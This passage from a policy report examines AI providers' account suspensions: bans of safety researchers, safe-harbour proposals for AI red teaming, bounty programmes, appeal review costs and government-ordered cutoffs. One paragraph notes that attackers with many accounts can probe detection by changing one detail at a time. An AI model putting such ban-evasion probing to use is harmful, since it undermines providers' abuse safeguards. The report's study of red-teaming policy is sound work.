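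Published totals can reveal some of these problems, but providers differ in how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on five questions about acceptable use, including how and how often each company enforces its policy. Anthropic scored 100%, Google 80% and OpenAI 60%. Even so, readers can't tell from Anthropic's figures how many of its bans were wrong. It could also publish the reasons for bans by category, the usual time to decide an appeal and the number of accounts it restored without an appeal.

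### Researchers who test the models

Researchers who look for flaws in AI models are particularly at risk of bans, because they have to ask a model for forbidden things to find out whether it will provide them. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whom OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during work in the public interest. Midjourney gave no warning or justification when it repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator plagiarised existing pictures. Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions.

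Fear of a ban can also affect what researchers study. Some choose harmless tricks over dangerous ones, or test Meta's open-weight Llama models on their own computers, where nobody can close an account. Longpre et al. based these observations on informal conversations with colleagues. They acknowledge that the sample leaves out people who had already been put off such research, so it could understate the problem.

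"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that providers make two promises to researchers who act in good faith. Under a "legal safe harbour", the provider would not sue them. Under a "technical safe harbour", it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and would restore any account it had wrongly suspended. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, stay away from other people's data and usually keep a flaw confidential for 90 days.

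The provider would not be the only judge of good faith. Universities or non-profit organisations could approve researchers in advance and give them access through their own API keys, taking responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, researchers could register their plans with the provider, which would work as follows:

1. The researcher gives their name, institution, API key and timetable, and lists the forbidden topics they intend to test.
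2. If the provider's software flags the account, staff look for a registration. Without one, they can suspend the account.
3. If there is one, they check that the institution is on an agreed list, that the flagged requests match the plan and that the researcher has followed the disclosure rules.
4. If they are still worried, they can suspend the account and contact the researcher's supervisor with their reasons.
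5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer.

This would make innocent explanations much easier to find, but it would give little protection to a talented amateur without an institution. Researchers who register would also tell the company in advance which flaws they hope to find, which is awkward if the results might embarrass it. They would reveal less by using a university's keys.

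The proposal wouldn't protect the freelance security tester either, because the freelancer uses Claude to test other people's websites and isn't testing Claude. The same method could still work if the freelancer registered each contract before starting, because a reviewer could then compare the flagged requests with the websites the contract covered.

### What providers have adopted

Before the proposal was published, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its legal protection to "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope unclear. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre then took the idea to the US government. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), they pointed out that Congress encourages protection for security research but had not done the same for research on AI safety.

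Later programmes have mostly dealt with lawsuits and rewards. HackerOne (2026), which runs flaw-reporting schemes for other companies, published a standard promise for them to adopt. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service and to support researchers if others sue them. The announcement named no company that had adopted the promise. It also doesn't mention account suspensions, though the exemptions might prevent some bans.

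In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) began offering rewards for reports of certain safety problems, including agents that attackers can hijack and ways to evade a ban. Ordinary jailbreaks don't qualify, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programs for particular dangers, such as biological weapons.

Anthropic also runs its reward scheme through HackerOne. In the policy it published there in May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who, "in our sole determination", act in good faith. Longpre and colleagues had objected to this kind of discretion two years earlier. The policy contains no promise about researchers' accounts, and it excludes jailbreaks, which researchers can report by email. Anthropic has separate schemes for flaws in its classifiers.

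A researcher could therefore report a serious flaw, face no lawsuit and still lose their account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that safe harbours cover suspensions as well as legal claims, and points out that companies can promise this by contract without waiting for a law. Companies would give up little by doing so, since they could still ban anyone who broke the agreed rules.

### Do reasons help attackers?

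A detailed explanation may teach an abuser what to change. Providers can reduce this risk by giving the category of the violation and keeping the method of detection secret. Useful categories would include forbidden content, an unsupported location, a stolen key, linked accounts and a government order. For forbidden content, the provider could also identify the conversation, since the user already knows what they typed. Anthropic already names a category for most refused API requests, so somebody who loses a whole account should probably be told at least as much.

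Withholding the reason for a suspension also does less to stop professional attackers than it appears to, because someone with 3,500 accounts can change one detail at a time and see which accounts stay active. An honest person with one account can't test this way and depends entirely on the notice to learn the reason.

A provider may still have good reasons to delay an explanation. When Anthropic was uncovering the espionage group's accounts in 2025, disclosing all the evidence after the first ban might have helped the group hide its other accounts. A provider could send a brief notice at once and withhold the details for a fixed period, perhaps 14 days. A senior employee outside the investigation should have to approve any extension, because the secrecy could otherwise easily become permanent.

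### What human review would cost

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 398,000 appeals for the first half of 2026. Reviewing them at an assumed 15 minutes each would take 99,500 hours. If a reviewer costs $50 an hour, the total would be about $5 million, or 44 cents for each account banned and $118 for each ban that Anthropic reversed.

Fifteen minutes per appeal may be too short. A reviewer could need several hours to read the freelancer's contracts and compare them with forty conversations. If appeals took an hour on average, the cost would rise to about $20 million.

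A sudden increase in appeals may be harder to manage than the cost. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025, and reviewing them at 15 minutes each would have taken 13,000 hours. It would then have had to expand from about 13 full-time reviewers to 100 within months, and train them well enough to recognise an honest security tester.

A script that opens 10,000 accounts can also file 10,000 appeals, so a provider could treat accounts it has linked to one script as a single case. Anyone who thinks their account was linked by mistake, perhaps because they share a VPN with the person running the script, should be able to contest the link separately.

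Tiered review would save time on the remaining appeals and still give difficult cases proper attention. Suppose reviewers spend two minutes on each of the 398,000 appeals and can set aside 60% as obvious abuse. They spend 15 minutes on each of the others, and two more hours on the hardest 5% of those, which is nearly 8,000 cases. The total is about 69,000 hours, less than it would take to spend 15 minutes on every appeal.

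The main risk is at the two-minute stage. If only 1% of the appeals rejected there were valid, almost 2,400 people would wrongly lose their accounts for good. The provider should regularly reopen a random sample of these appeals. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 should include about ten mistakes, enough to estimate roughly how common they are.

### When a government gives the order

A coerced cutoff needs a separate procedure, because the provider may agree with the customer and still have to comply. Some parts of that procedure already exist. *The Santa Clara Principles* ask governments to let companies publish demands to remove accounts, unless a ban on publishing has a clear legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. They also ask governments to report their own demands. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a transparent and fair process set out in law. The rest of this sequence is this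 report's own synthesis.

| Step | What should happen | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Written legal basis | Officials state the law and the facts in writing | Urgency, or an informal request that the provider is afraid to refuse |
| Narrowest compliance | The provider cuts off only the people the order covers | An immediate deadline, if it can't identify them |
| Notice to users | The provider names the government and the law | A secrecy order |
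| Challenge in court | The provider and its customers can both sue | Secrecy, or an order that ends before a judge rules |
| Publication | The order becomes public after a fixed time | Secret evidence |
| Expiry | The order lapses unless officials justify it again | Routine renewal |

In an emergency, officials may have to request a suspension by telephone. The request could take effect immediately and lapse after 24 hours if no written order followed. This rule would also help with less public requests, such as the one that reportedly led Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications firm in 2026. If officials won't put a request in writing, the provider should treat the cutoff as its own decision and give the customer reasons and an appeal.

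When an order is urgent, a provider may be unable to limit a suspension to the users the order covers. Anthropic, for example, had no time after the June order to work out which users were foreign nationals. Providers could prepare by verifying everyone's nationality now, but that would be very intrusive, and such orders are rare. Officials would do better to allow a few days for checks, or to exempt customers the provider has already verified, unless they can show that even a short delay is dangerous.

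Customers can challenge an order only if they know about it. Legion LegalTech sued the government within 11 days because Anthropic had announced who was responsible. If a secrecy order had forced Anthropic to blame a technical fault, Legion would not have known whom to sue. A judge should therefore have to approve any ban on telling users about an order, and set an end date for the ban.

Providers could also publish how many government orders they receive to cut customers off. Anthropic links to reports on government requests for customers' data, but its page has no figure for these orders. Even where the law forbids details, a provider might be able to publish a range, such as "between 1 and 10".

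With an expiry date, officials who want a cutoff to continue have to justify it again, as they would have had to on 26 June if the June order had lapsed after 14 days. An expiry date would achieve little if they could issue the same order the next morning, so renewal should require current evidence and a judge's approval. The same should apply to reimposing an order that officials have withdrawn. The Commerce Department kept the power to reimpose its controls on Fable 5 when it lifted them, which helps explain why Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce".
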